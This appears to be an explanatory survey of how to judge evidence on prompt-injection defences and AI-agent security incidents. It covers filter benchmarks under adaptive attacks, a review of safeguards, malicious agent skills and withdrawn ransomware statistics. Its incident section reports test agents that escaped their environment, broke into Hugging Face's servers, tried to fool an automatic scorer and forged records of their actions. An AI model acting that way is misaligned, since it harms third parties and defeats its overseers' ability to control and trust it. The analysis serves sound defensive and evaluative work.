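*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The basic version used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for) as an agent with no defence. Adding a further check raised this to 6.57 times, and some attacks still succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to using Python, even in a restricted form, because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can go.

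Finally, someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and the problem of users tiring of approval requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has trouble thinking through such policies. Benchmark results don't include the mistakes that an ordinary company would make with them.

### Design rules for agents

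Many developers will not build anything as elaborate as CaMeL, but they can limit what an agent can do. The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* centrally claims that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. Conffab quotes this claim under the same title. The paper therefore proposes patterns that restrict an agent to certain kinds of task. It applies them to ten example agents, which helps designers see how to use the patterns but doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed.

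In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a combination of three abilities that makes data theft possible:

- access to private data, which gives the attacker something to steal
- exposure to untrusted content, which lets the attacker's instructions in
- external communication, which lets the data out

An agent that lacks any one of these is much harder to use for theft. For example, an assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up their accounts could draft replies for an employee to send, so that it could not send an account number to a stranger by itself. The rule is about theft, so it does not protect against an instruction to delete the accounts.

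Meta published a similar rule, the Agents Rule of Two, on 31 October 2025. According to a post by Willison that Glama (2025) reproduces, the rule drew on the lethal trifecta and on a rule from Google's Chrome team. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without supervision should do at most two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and be able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise. The third property is wider than in Willison's version because it includes actions such as deleting a file.

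To apply the Rule of Two to the customer service assistant, a developer would list everything it reads. The assistant has the first property because it reads customers' emails, which are untrustworthy, and the second because it can see account records. If it can also issue refunds or send replies, it has all three, and the developer has to remove one property or have an employee approve those actions.

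Both rules rest mainly on reasoning, and part of that reasoning needs no experiment, since an agent with no way to send data cannot leak it. But it is hard to know whether a real product has no such route, because a developer could easily overlook one like the automatically contacted web address in EchoLeak. Two of the three properties can also be enough for harm. For example, an agent that reads web pages and posts messages could publish an attacker's text without seeing any private data.

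Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, but neither rule was among them. The defences that restricted an agent's actions generally did better than filters, which fits the reasoning behind both rules but doesn't test them directly. Researchers could do that by building several versions of one agent, each missing a different one of the three abilities, and measuring both successful attacks and completed tasks. Measuring completed tasks matters because the combination of all three abilities makes many assistants useful.

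### Claimed protection and adaptive tests

Companies often sell filters that scan text for prompt injections before an agent reads it. A vendor's claim that its filter detects 99% of attacks applies only to the attacks in the vendor's test. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails, of which 10 contain attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails will probably catch all 10 attacks. It will also flag about 100 harmless emails, so about 10 out of 11 warnings will be wrong.

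Ma and colleagues write that developers of defences against indirect prompt injection report strong protection, but that most test only against fixed attacks written in advance. To measure the difference this makes, they tried one fixed attack and then had a language model revise it over six rounds. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and didn't know which defence was in place. This attacker is weaker than the one in a full adaptive test, and many real criminals could copy the method.

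The results for GPT-4o-mini include two filters from companies, Meta's PromptGuard and one from ProtectAI:

| Defence | Main approach | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
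| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Restricts actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It blocked the fixed attack in all 389 cases, which would normally be convincing evidence of a success rate below 1%, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28% of cases. With PIGuard, the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell by about a third. Meta's filter hardly interfered with ordinary work but stopped few of the attacks.

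In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues required the adaptive attack to use new text, even where the old text already worked well. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide to the risk.

The choice of model can also make a defence look better than it is. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude-Haiku-4.5. A vendor who tested a useless filter on that model could truthfully report that more than 99% of attacks had failed. Readers should look for the attack success rate without the defence, just as they should for a control in a test of an attack.

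The results also depend on how fully the user specifies the task. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to a document or web page. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. But runs without a defence showed the same pattern. This matters because people often use agents so that they don't have to spell everything out.

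Peer review did not prevent these failures. PIGuard appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and DRIFT at NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. Defences against doctored images had failed in a similar way years earlier. Ma and colleagues recount that researchers broke many of those defences in 2018, and that in 2020 another team broke 13 more whose creators had already tried adaptive tests. An author's statement that a test was adaptive is therefore not enough, because the author may not have tried very hard to break the defence.

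The defences that Ma and colleagues tested include PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE, which two of the team, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, helped to create. This makes the bad results for PIGuard and DRIFT more credible, since the team had reason to hope for better ones, but the good results for ROPE need an independent test. The team gives no confidence intervals and says that it relies only on large gaps between results.

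*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested defences against stronger attackers. According to Ma and colleagues, these attackers had far more computing power, full knowledge of the defence and, in some cases, help from human experts. They raised the success rate against many published defences to more than 90%. This shows that a determined attacker can break those defences, while the six-round test better indicates what an attack with few resources can do.

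Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that restrict an agent's actions, such as CaMeL, so the evidence that CaMeL resists adaptive attacks comes partly from tests with weaker attackers and partly from the logic of its design. CaMeL is still better supported than a filter, because a filter has to recognise text that an attacker can keep rewriting.

### The review of 98 sources

Tests of ten defences cover only a small part of what researchers and practitioners have proposed. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the results reported in 88 studies, with the models and attacks behind each figure. The catalogue makes defences easier to find, but the figures are still the original authors' own.

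In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) more usefully asked whether anyone had tested each defence against the attack it was meant to stop. They screened 186 sources on attacks against AI agents and kept 98. Unlike Chu, they included advisories, incident reports and other grey literature if the source could be attributed and gave enough technical detail to identify a specific attack path, effect or safeguard. But they searched mainly Google Scholar and arXiv, so they probably missed many blog posts.

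From these sources they extracted 284 attacks, 452 safeguards and 660 links between an attack and a safeguard. A link means that a source explicitly proposed the safeguard against that attack or tested it in an experiment. They then rated the tested links:

| Result | Links | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32 | The safeguard addressed the core of the attack and left little success |
| Partial | 107 | It helped, but left important gaps or needed restrictive assumptions |
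| Limited | 139 | Protection was weak, indirect or easily lost |
| Not tested | 382 | The source gave no test against that attack |

Of the 660 links, 278 (42%) had been tested, and 32 of those (12%) were rated strong. If a blog post or paper recommends a safeguard against a named attack, readers shouldn't assume that anyone has tested it against that attack.

The figures don't mean that only 12% of defences work, because one safeguard can appear in several links, and a safeguard with a limited rating against one attack may do better against another. Some of the weak results also come from papers about new attacks, which often include tests of a few existing defences to show that the attack gets past them. Their authors have little reason to set up those defences as well as possible.

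The strong ratings could also be too generous. A safeguard could earn one by working under the conditions of the original test, which need not include an attacker who adapts. PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack shows how misleading a test without such an attacker can be.

Two people coded the sources independently and often disagreed about what to count. One found 280 attacks and the other 251, with only 164 in common. For safeguards, the totals were 412 and 218, with 172 in common. They agreed fairly well on how to classify the attacks both had found (79%, kappa 0.75). Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed only 41% of the time on which part of a system a safeguard protects (kappa 0.37).

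The team settled these disagreements by rechecking the sources, but another team could well reach different totals. The main agreement figures also exclude the ratings of strong, partial and limited, which require more judgement than most other categories. The exact count of 32 is therefore much less reliable than the general finding that most links have no test and few of the tested ones show strong protection.

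The review also found that nearly all the safeguards aim to prevent, detect or contain an attack. Only 16 of the 452 help to repair the damage or recover afterwards, for example by removing planted text from an agent's memory. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that their counts reflect only what people have written about.

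## Company incident reports and measurements in real use

Incident reports describe attacks on real systems with real passwords and busy staff, so they can show whether anyone uses an attack, whom attackers target and what they take. Laboratory tests cannot show this, though they can measure how often an attack works.

The company that writes an incident report usually holds the logs as well, so it decides what to release. A company that suffered an attack may want the attacker to look brilliant and its own staff to look quick. A company whose model the attacker used may want credit for catching the misuse, and may benefit if readers conclude that the model is powerful. These interests don't make a report false, but they make it important to know which claims someone outside the company could have checked.

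### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. The company published a short announcement and a full report, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the announcement, Anthropic first noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September.

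A news article from the next day, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), gives the main claims:

- Claude Code automated 80–90% of the work of the intrusions.
- The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.
- Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.
- This was the first publicly reported case of its kind.

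The full report is 13 pages long. The Stork.ai post *Anthropic's AI attack story* complains that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other companies search their own networks for the same attacker. These include internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. According to the post, Anthropic also gave no sample commands or log extracts, whereas security companies such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike usually publish pages of such data.

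The complaint is reasonable, but it applies to some claims more than others. If Anthropic had published the attackers' addresses, a company that found them in its own logs could have confirmed an intrusion, and other investigators might have recognised the group. The addresses would have been almost no help in establishing how much of the work Claude did. The evidence for that, Anthropic's most striking claim, is in the records of Claude's sessions, which Anthropic holds. To support the claim, Anthropic would have had to let an outsider read a sample of those records.

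The outsider would also need to know what the 80–90% is a percentage of. Suppose an agent runs 900 commands while its human operators make 100 decisions. The agent has taken 90% of the steps, but if the operators picked every target and approved every theft, most people would say the operators ran the campaign. Counting hours instead of steps could give a different figure.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep such details from the public. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, it banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and gave its findings to government agencies and industry partners. Some of those it informed could probably check parts of its story. A public statement from one target that it had found the intrusion in its own logs would be better evidence than further detail from Anthropic.

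The three claims are therefore not equally credible. Anthropic quite likely did find and ban accounts that people were using for attacks, since the admission is awkward for the company that sells the product. The attribution to China is harder to assess without the evidence behind it. The 80–90% figure is the weakest of the three, and it also suits Anthropic, which had recently argued that AI models had become "genuinely useful for cybersecurity operations".

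Later citations of the report, such as the one in Chu's survey, have not made the case stronger, because the people who cited it presumably had no more access to the logs than any other reader.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders could check much more about the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers.

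Hugging Face's first account of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is dated 16 July. It describes more than 17,000 recorded events and attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reported the attack to the police or similar agencies but did not yet know which model was involved. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an "open-weight" model, meaning one that anybody can download and run without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Victims often cannot identify an attacker from their logs, even when the logs record what the attacker did.

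The two companies made the connection on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. This is strong evidence because each company had found its part before they shared their findings. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

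Hugging Face followed on 27 July with a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, using its own logs and logs the agents had left on an outside server from which they ran the attack.

Two more reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the other is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

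Some evidence came from outside the two companies. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* describes how a security firm's monitoring found two public collections of files where the agents had stored their tools and stolen data. The firm listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them (94%).

| Source | Evidence available to its authors | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs, and agent logs from an outside server | Could not see inside OpenAI |
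| OpenAI | Its own systems, the agents' records and information from Hugging Face | Reports on its own conduct |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI set the scope and could redact |
| SC Media | 510 objects that the agents had left in public | Covers under 9 of about 108 hours |

Other companies were able to use what Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog, which makes a program in OpenAI's test environment, confirmed a flaw in the program and listed eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI in its release notes. Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, matched each stage of the break-in to its own detection rules. Elastic had a product to promote and was not verifying the incident, but this kind of work requires a report with technical detail.

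### Where the accounts agree and differ

The accounts agree that the agents got in through the system that processes datasets uploaded to Hugging Face, and that the attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI considers this the date of the last meaningful attack, Hugging Face reports cutting off access then, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the transcripts lost access at that time.

OpenAI and the outside investigators both attribute the attack mainly to the unreleased research model and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators is weaker evidence than the match between OpenAI's files and Hugging Face's, because the investigators got their transcripts from OpenAI, and OpenAI used their findings in its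 own analysis.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test they were taking. It noted that the only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link with such tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

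Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of the agents' motive, since they could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from what the agents did. But written reasoning may not fully explain a model's behaviour, and several hundred agents may not all have had the same aim. Both accounts fit the same list of stolen files, so a victim's report is usually more reliable on what an attacker took than on why.

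### How independent the outside investigation was

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher working under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They could not run tests on the research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

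OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how the attackers behaved but not what share of agents became attackers. The investigators said so in a draft, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an unauthorised message board during the attack. Some of these were also in the first set.

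With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them (58%) had joined the attack. The 58% still applies only to agents that found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators did not study those that never found it.

The investigators also checked how complete their set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. (Even if they had traced all 100, the true share could have been as low as 97%.) Many transcripts had gaps, so they judged that the set contained a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Few company reports estimate how much is missing from their data.

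Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had tampered with it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them but say that they might not have noticed. Hugging Face also used AI for its reconstruction, but chose GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that had no part in the incident, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands.

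OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

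A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access to companies that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US air crashes. That is a fair objection to calling the investigation fully independent, but it still gives readers much more evidence than they have for GTG-1002, where the published case comes from Anthropic alone.

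Readers should also avoid counting this investigation more than once. METR, Redwood and LessWrong all have pages about it, and the one on Redwood's website is a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title.

### What rests on OpenAI alone

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was outside their remit. Several of its claims therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's word:

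- what its agents did in May and June, before the attack
- how agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, up to 19 July
- that the incident did not affect customers' data or OpenAI's products
- how it trained the research model, about which it also removed some details from the investigators' report
- that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe
- that its planned changes will prevent a repeat

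The investigators comment on only one of these, and only in passing. They thought OpenAI's filters for hacking requests, which were off during the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a large security company, helped validate its key findings. But OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, so this gives readers less assurance than results that investigators publish themselves.

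Nobody else has checked OpenAI's claims, but some are more credible than others. OpenAI had little reason to falsely admit that its staff noticed suspicious activity in June and let the test continue. The claim that customers were unaffected is more convenient for OpenAI, so it needs stronger evidence.

### Malicious agent skills

Even a thoroughly checked incident is weak evidence of how common such attacks are, since companies may never detect or report others. Researchers need to examine many systems and count the attacks to estimate their frequency.

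Agent skills suit such a count because public sites offer so many of them. A skill is a package of instructions, often with some code, that a user adds to an AI agent so it can do a new kind of task, such as filling in expense forms. A malicious skill might fill in the forms correctly but also send the user's passwords to an attacker.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports a study of 98,380 skills. The researchers identified 4,287 as suspicious and ran them to see what they did. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed every skill that had behaved suspiciously. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both rated this at least "probable".

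| Stage | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 98,380 | 100% |
| Suspicious candidates | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Suspicious behaviour when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

There are 27 times as many candidates as confirmed cases. A security company that stopped at the candidates could truthfully announce that it had flagged more than 4,000 skills, and many readers would take that as the number of malicious ones. A user who installs 20 skills at random from this collection has about a 59% chance of getting at least one candidate, but about a 3% chance of getting at least one confirmed malicious skill. Anyone comparing a company's count with an academic one should first find out which stage each count comes from.

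Most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious turned out to be harmless tools. They included password managers and security testing programs, which have good reasons to do what a scanner looks for. A password manager, for example, has to access passwords.

The two reviewers disagreed about nine of the 762 skills. If each rated about a fifth as malicious, kappa is roughly 0.96, close to perfect agreement. They settled the nine cases with extra evidence, such as recordings of network traffic that showed passwords leaving the computer. People evidently find it much easier to agree on what a program did than on how to classify a safeguard from its description.

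The figure of 157 is probably too low. A malicious skill may do nothing during the test because it is set to activate on a certain date or has detected that it is in a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. The researchers took steps against such evasion, but some skills still contained inactive code. They also did not run the other 94,093 skills. If one in 1,000 of those were malicious, the total would rise by 94 to 251.

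*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, gives more reasons to be careful with results from a sandbox. It used one AI agent to write malicious skills and another to check them by running each with a request that matched its advertised purpose. A skill could fail the check because the agent never used it or because a typing error stopped its code, so failing would not show that the skill's author meant no harm.

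The benchmark also verifies a skill with planted instructions as malicious if the agent notices them and refuses to follow them. That makes sense for testing scanners, which should flag such a skill anyway. But a skill "verified as malicious" may not have done any harm, so readers need to check whether a study counted malicious skills or successful attacks.

The share of malicious skills also doesn't show how many people they reach. An ordinary user's risk per installation would be well below 0.16% if all 157 were rarely installed, but it could be far higher if one of them were among the most popular skills. An estimate of the risk to users would have to weight each skill by its number of installations.

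### Decoy systems and live web pages

Researchers can also set up decoy systems (honeypots) and record who attacks them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so almost any visit is worth examining. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI services across several regions and cloud providers. Zenity argues that researchers mostly study attacks they have carried out themselves and know little about what real attackers do.

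Zenity reports that attackers arrived almost immediately. Some tried to exploit software flaws within a day of their CVE entries being published. Others tried to take over models to run their own programs at the owner's expense. One attacker used a hijacked model to power an automated hacking tool aimed at a live website.

Zenity sells security products for AI agents and wrote the post to introduce a series. The post does not give the number of decoys, attackers or attacks, so it is evidence that these attacks happen, but not of how often they do. A count of attacks per decoy per day, excluding ordinary scanning, would be much more useful.

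The specific attacks in the post mostly exploit ordinary software flaws and badly protected servers rather than how a model interprets text. This fits the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers prefer simple methods. But Zenity's choice of decoys may explain part of the pattern. Exposed servers attract people who scan the internet for them, but they are a poor way to find instructions hidden in a web page for an AI agent to read.

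To measure that kind of prompt injection, researchers have to search live web pages, and the result depends heavily on what they count. Suppose a program reads 10 million pages and finds 2,000 with instructions addressed to AI systems. People read all 2,000 and find that 1,700 are jokes, researchers' tests or requests not to copy the text, while 300 try to steal data or otherwise cause harm. The researchers could report 2,000 prompt injections, or one page in 5,000, or they could report only the 300 harmful ones, about one page in 33,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet a harmful one about once a month.

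All these figures would be correct, but readers would learn almost nothing about the risk from a headline that gave the number 2,000 without a denominator. The choice of pages also matters, because agents don't visit pages at random and an attacker would probably put instructions where agents are likely to go, such as product reviews or software documentation. Finding an instruction on a page also doesn't show that any agent has obeyed it. A web search can therefore measure how often people attempt the attack, but researchers need laboratory tests or logs from real agents to estimate how often it succeeds.

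### What incident reporting would let outsiders check

Several proposals aim to make incident reports easier to check. METR made one shortly before its staff went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents had tried to deceive people. Investigators would also look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and suggested quicker, narrower investigations as a first step.

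The investigation at OpenAI was the narrower kind. It covered most of the factual questions in METR's proposal, but not whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry about how to report security incidents that involve AI agents, and focuses on the records a company would need to keep. An ordinary AI system may fail in one exchange, but an agent can go wrong over a long series of steps that involve several tools and other agents. The experts therefore want companies to record the whole series, including the content and source of everything the agent read. The record should also distinguish what the agent was allowed to do from what it did.

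Such records would help to settle several of the claims in this section and earlier ones:

| Claim | Record that would help an outsider check it |
|---|---|
| An AI agent did 80–90% of the work | Who or what started each action, and which actions a person approved |
| A planted instruction caused the theft | Everything the agent had read, with the origin of each item |
| An attacker changed the agent's memory | Each change to the memory, with its source |
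| Agents worked together | Messages between agents, with the identity and permissions of each |

EU law requires that certain AI systems produce logs and that these be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a company may not discover a slow attack until after those six months. They also want the logs stored where an agent can't secretly alter them, and the false entries in the OpenAI transcripts show why this is needed.

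A legal duty to report may not cover many of the flaws that interest security researchers. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but a weakness such as EchoLeak falls outside this duty unless it leads to a kind of harm the law lists. Many discoveries would therefore still reach the public through coordinated disclosure, if at all.

Reporting also carries risks. An attacker might break into a system so that the law forces its owner to reveal confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories and avoid narrative, so that readers can't easily identify the company. This would make incidents easier to count, but readers couldn't use such a report to check a detailed story like Anthropic's. The proposal partly addresses this by giving different levels of detail to the public, to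 people who need to reproduce an incident and to courts.

Companies that fear exposure may also report too little. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation, where some reports are compulsory and others voluntary, identifying details are removed, and those who report are protected from punishment. They present their list for AI agents as preliminary and leave open which items should be compulsory.

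## False, withdrawn and vanished sources

Outsiders can't check many incident reports because a company holds the evidence. But some unreviewed sources mislead people with errors that any reader could have caught using a calculator. A correction may follow, but it often doesn't reach the people who saw the original claim.

### The 80% ransomware claim

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper released in April 2025, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Working papers usually come out before peer review. Two of the four authors were affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

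The paper listed eight criminal groups as "AI-enabled" and counted all the attacks recorded for them, which came to 2,272 out of 2,811, or 80.83%. This measures how active the groups were, not how often they used AI. If one member of LockBit, the largest group, had once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would count as AI-driven.

The denominator is wrong too. The figure of 2,811, which a reader would take to be all recorded ransomware attacks, is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by ten groups in another of the paper's tables. The 80.83% therefore appears to be eight groups' share of ten groups' attacks. The other two groups, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539. The table's title describes all ten groups as associated with AI, and on that basis the share would be 100%. If the ten groups carried out almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, as the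 paper also says, the eight groups' share of all attacks was about 65%.

Critics mostly objected to the label "AI-enabled". Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, noted that the paper doesn't define the term or provide a dataset. The paper cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but none of them mention AI. In its list of eight groups, a CISA advisory is the source for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which together account for 75% of the 2,272 attacks. For Akira, which accounts for another 314, the source is an article whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks counted happened before then.

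Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He pointed out that some of the supposedly AI-driven groups were operating before generative AI became popular. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

Gooding also describes the commercial interests involved. Safe Security sells an AI-based product for measuring cyber risk, and the paper urges companies to adopt AI in managing that risk. The MIT programme that published it is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on working papers. Many readers presumably took the MIT name as a sign that independent experts had checked the work. (Gooding's employer, Socket, also sells security software, but readers can check her main objections against the paper and the advisories.)

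After the criticism, MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Siegel said the main points were that ransomware groups were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. This is a much weaker claim than the 80.83% figure, which researchers can't already know if they still need a way to measure the use of AI.

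The withdrawal doesn't show that the true share is zero. Beaumont said in October 2025 that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, but IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) describes a ransomware attack from March 2026 in which IBM's analysts found a script they believed AI had written. They called the script "mediocre" but warned that even a simple script like this lets an attacker steal data and move through a network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found "indications" that AI can meaningfully help ransomware attackers, but said it was unclear whether AI had enabled attacks well beyond the attackers' own skill. Criminals clearly use AI in some ransomware attacks, but nobody has a credible estimate of how many.

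### Circular citation

Strictly, circular citation means two sources cite each other, with no outside support for either. People also use the term loosely for several articles that all rest on one source. The second kind is probably more common, and it misleads in the same way, because a reader who finds six articles may think there are six pieces of evidence.

The 80% claim spread like this. MIT Sloan repeated it in a blog post, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a summary of The Register's report on the withdrawal. Other sites followed:

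- Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data".
- TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* restated the claim the other way round and predicted that the 20% would shrink.
- Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, reported it on the technology site Dataconomy.
- Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, repeated it on his blog, and the site Security Boulevard republished his post.
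- CISO Platform's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* is the same post at another address.

None of these pages adds evidence. The exact number makes their common origin easy to spot, since two independent studies are unlikely to both arrive at 80.83%. The wording also became stronger as the claim spread, starting in the paper itself. One passage attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which could be true of a group that used AI only once, while the executive summary says that AI "drives" the attacks.

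Articles that repeat a claim may not be corrected when the claim is withdrawn. A July 2026 copy of Sivesind's article has no correction. A March 2026 copy of the TechRadar story that repeated the claim has none either, although the same reporter wrote TechRadar's later story on the withdrawal. A reader who searches for the number can easily find the claim without learning that it was withdrawn.

A second statistic changed meaning between its source and the paper. Siegel and colleagues write that "AI-generated phishing emails" have increased by over 1,000% since 2022. Their source is a press release from the security company SlashNext, whose title gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That figure covers all phishing emails. The press release suggests that generative AI caused the increase, but the figure doesn't show how many of the emails AI wrote.

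In October 2026 a similar statistic appeared in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, which reports on a survey by the security company Semperis. *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes*, from the French site Clubic, breaks the 84% into two parts. Attackers reportedly used AI themselves in 40% of attacks, and in 44% they exploited the victim's own AI systems. These are different problems with different remedies, so the 84% doesn't confirm the earlier 80% or show a small rise from it. Adding the two parts also gives the correct total only if no attack falls into both groups.

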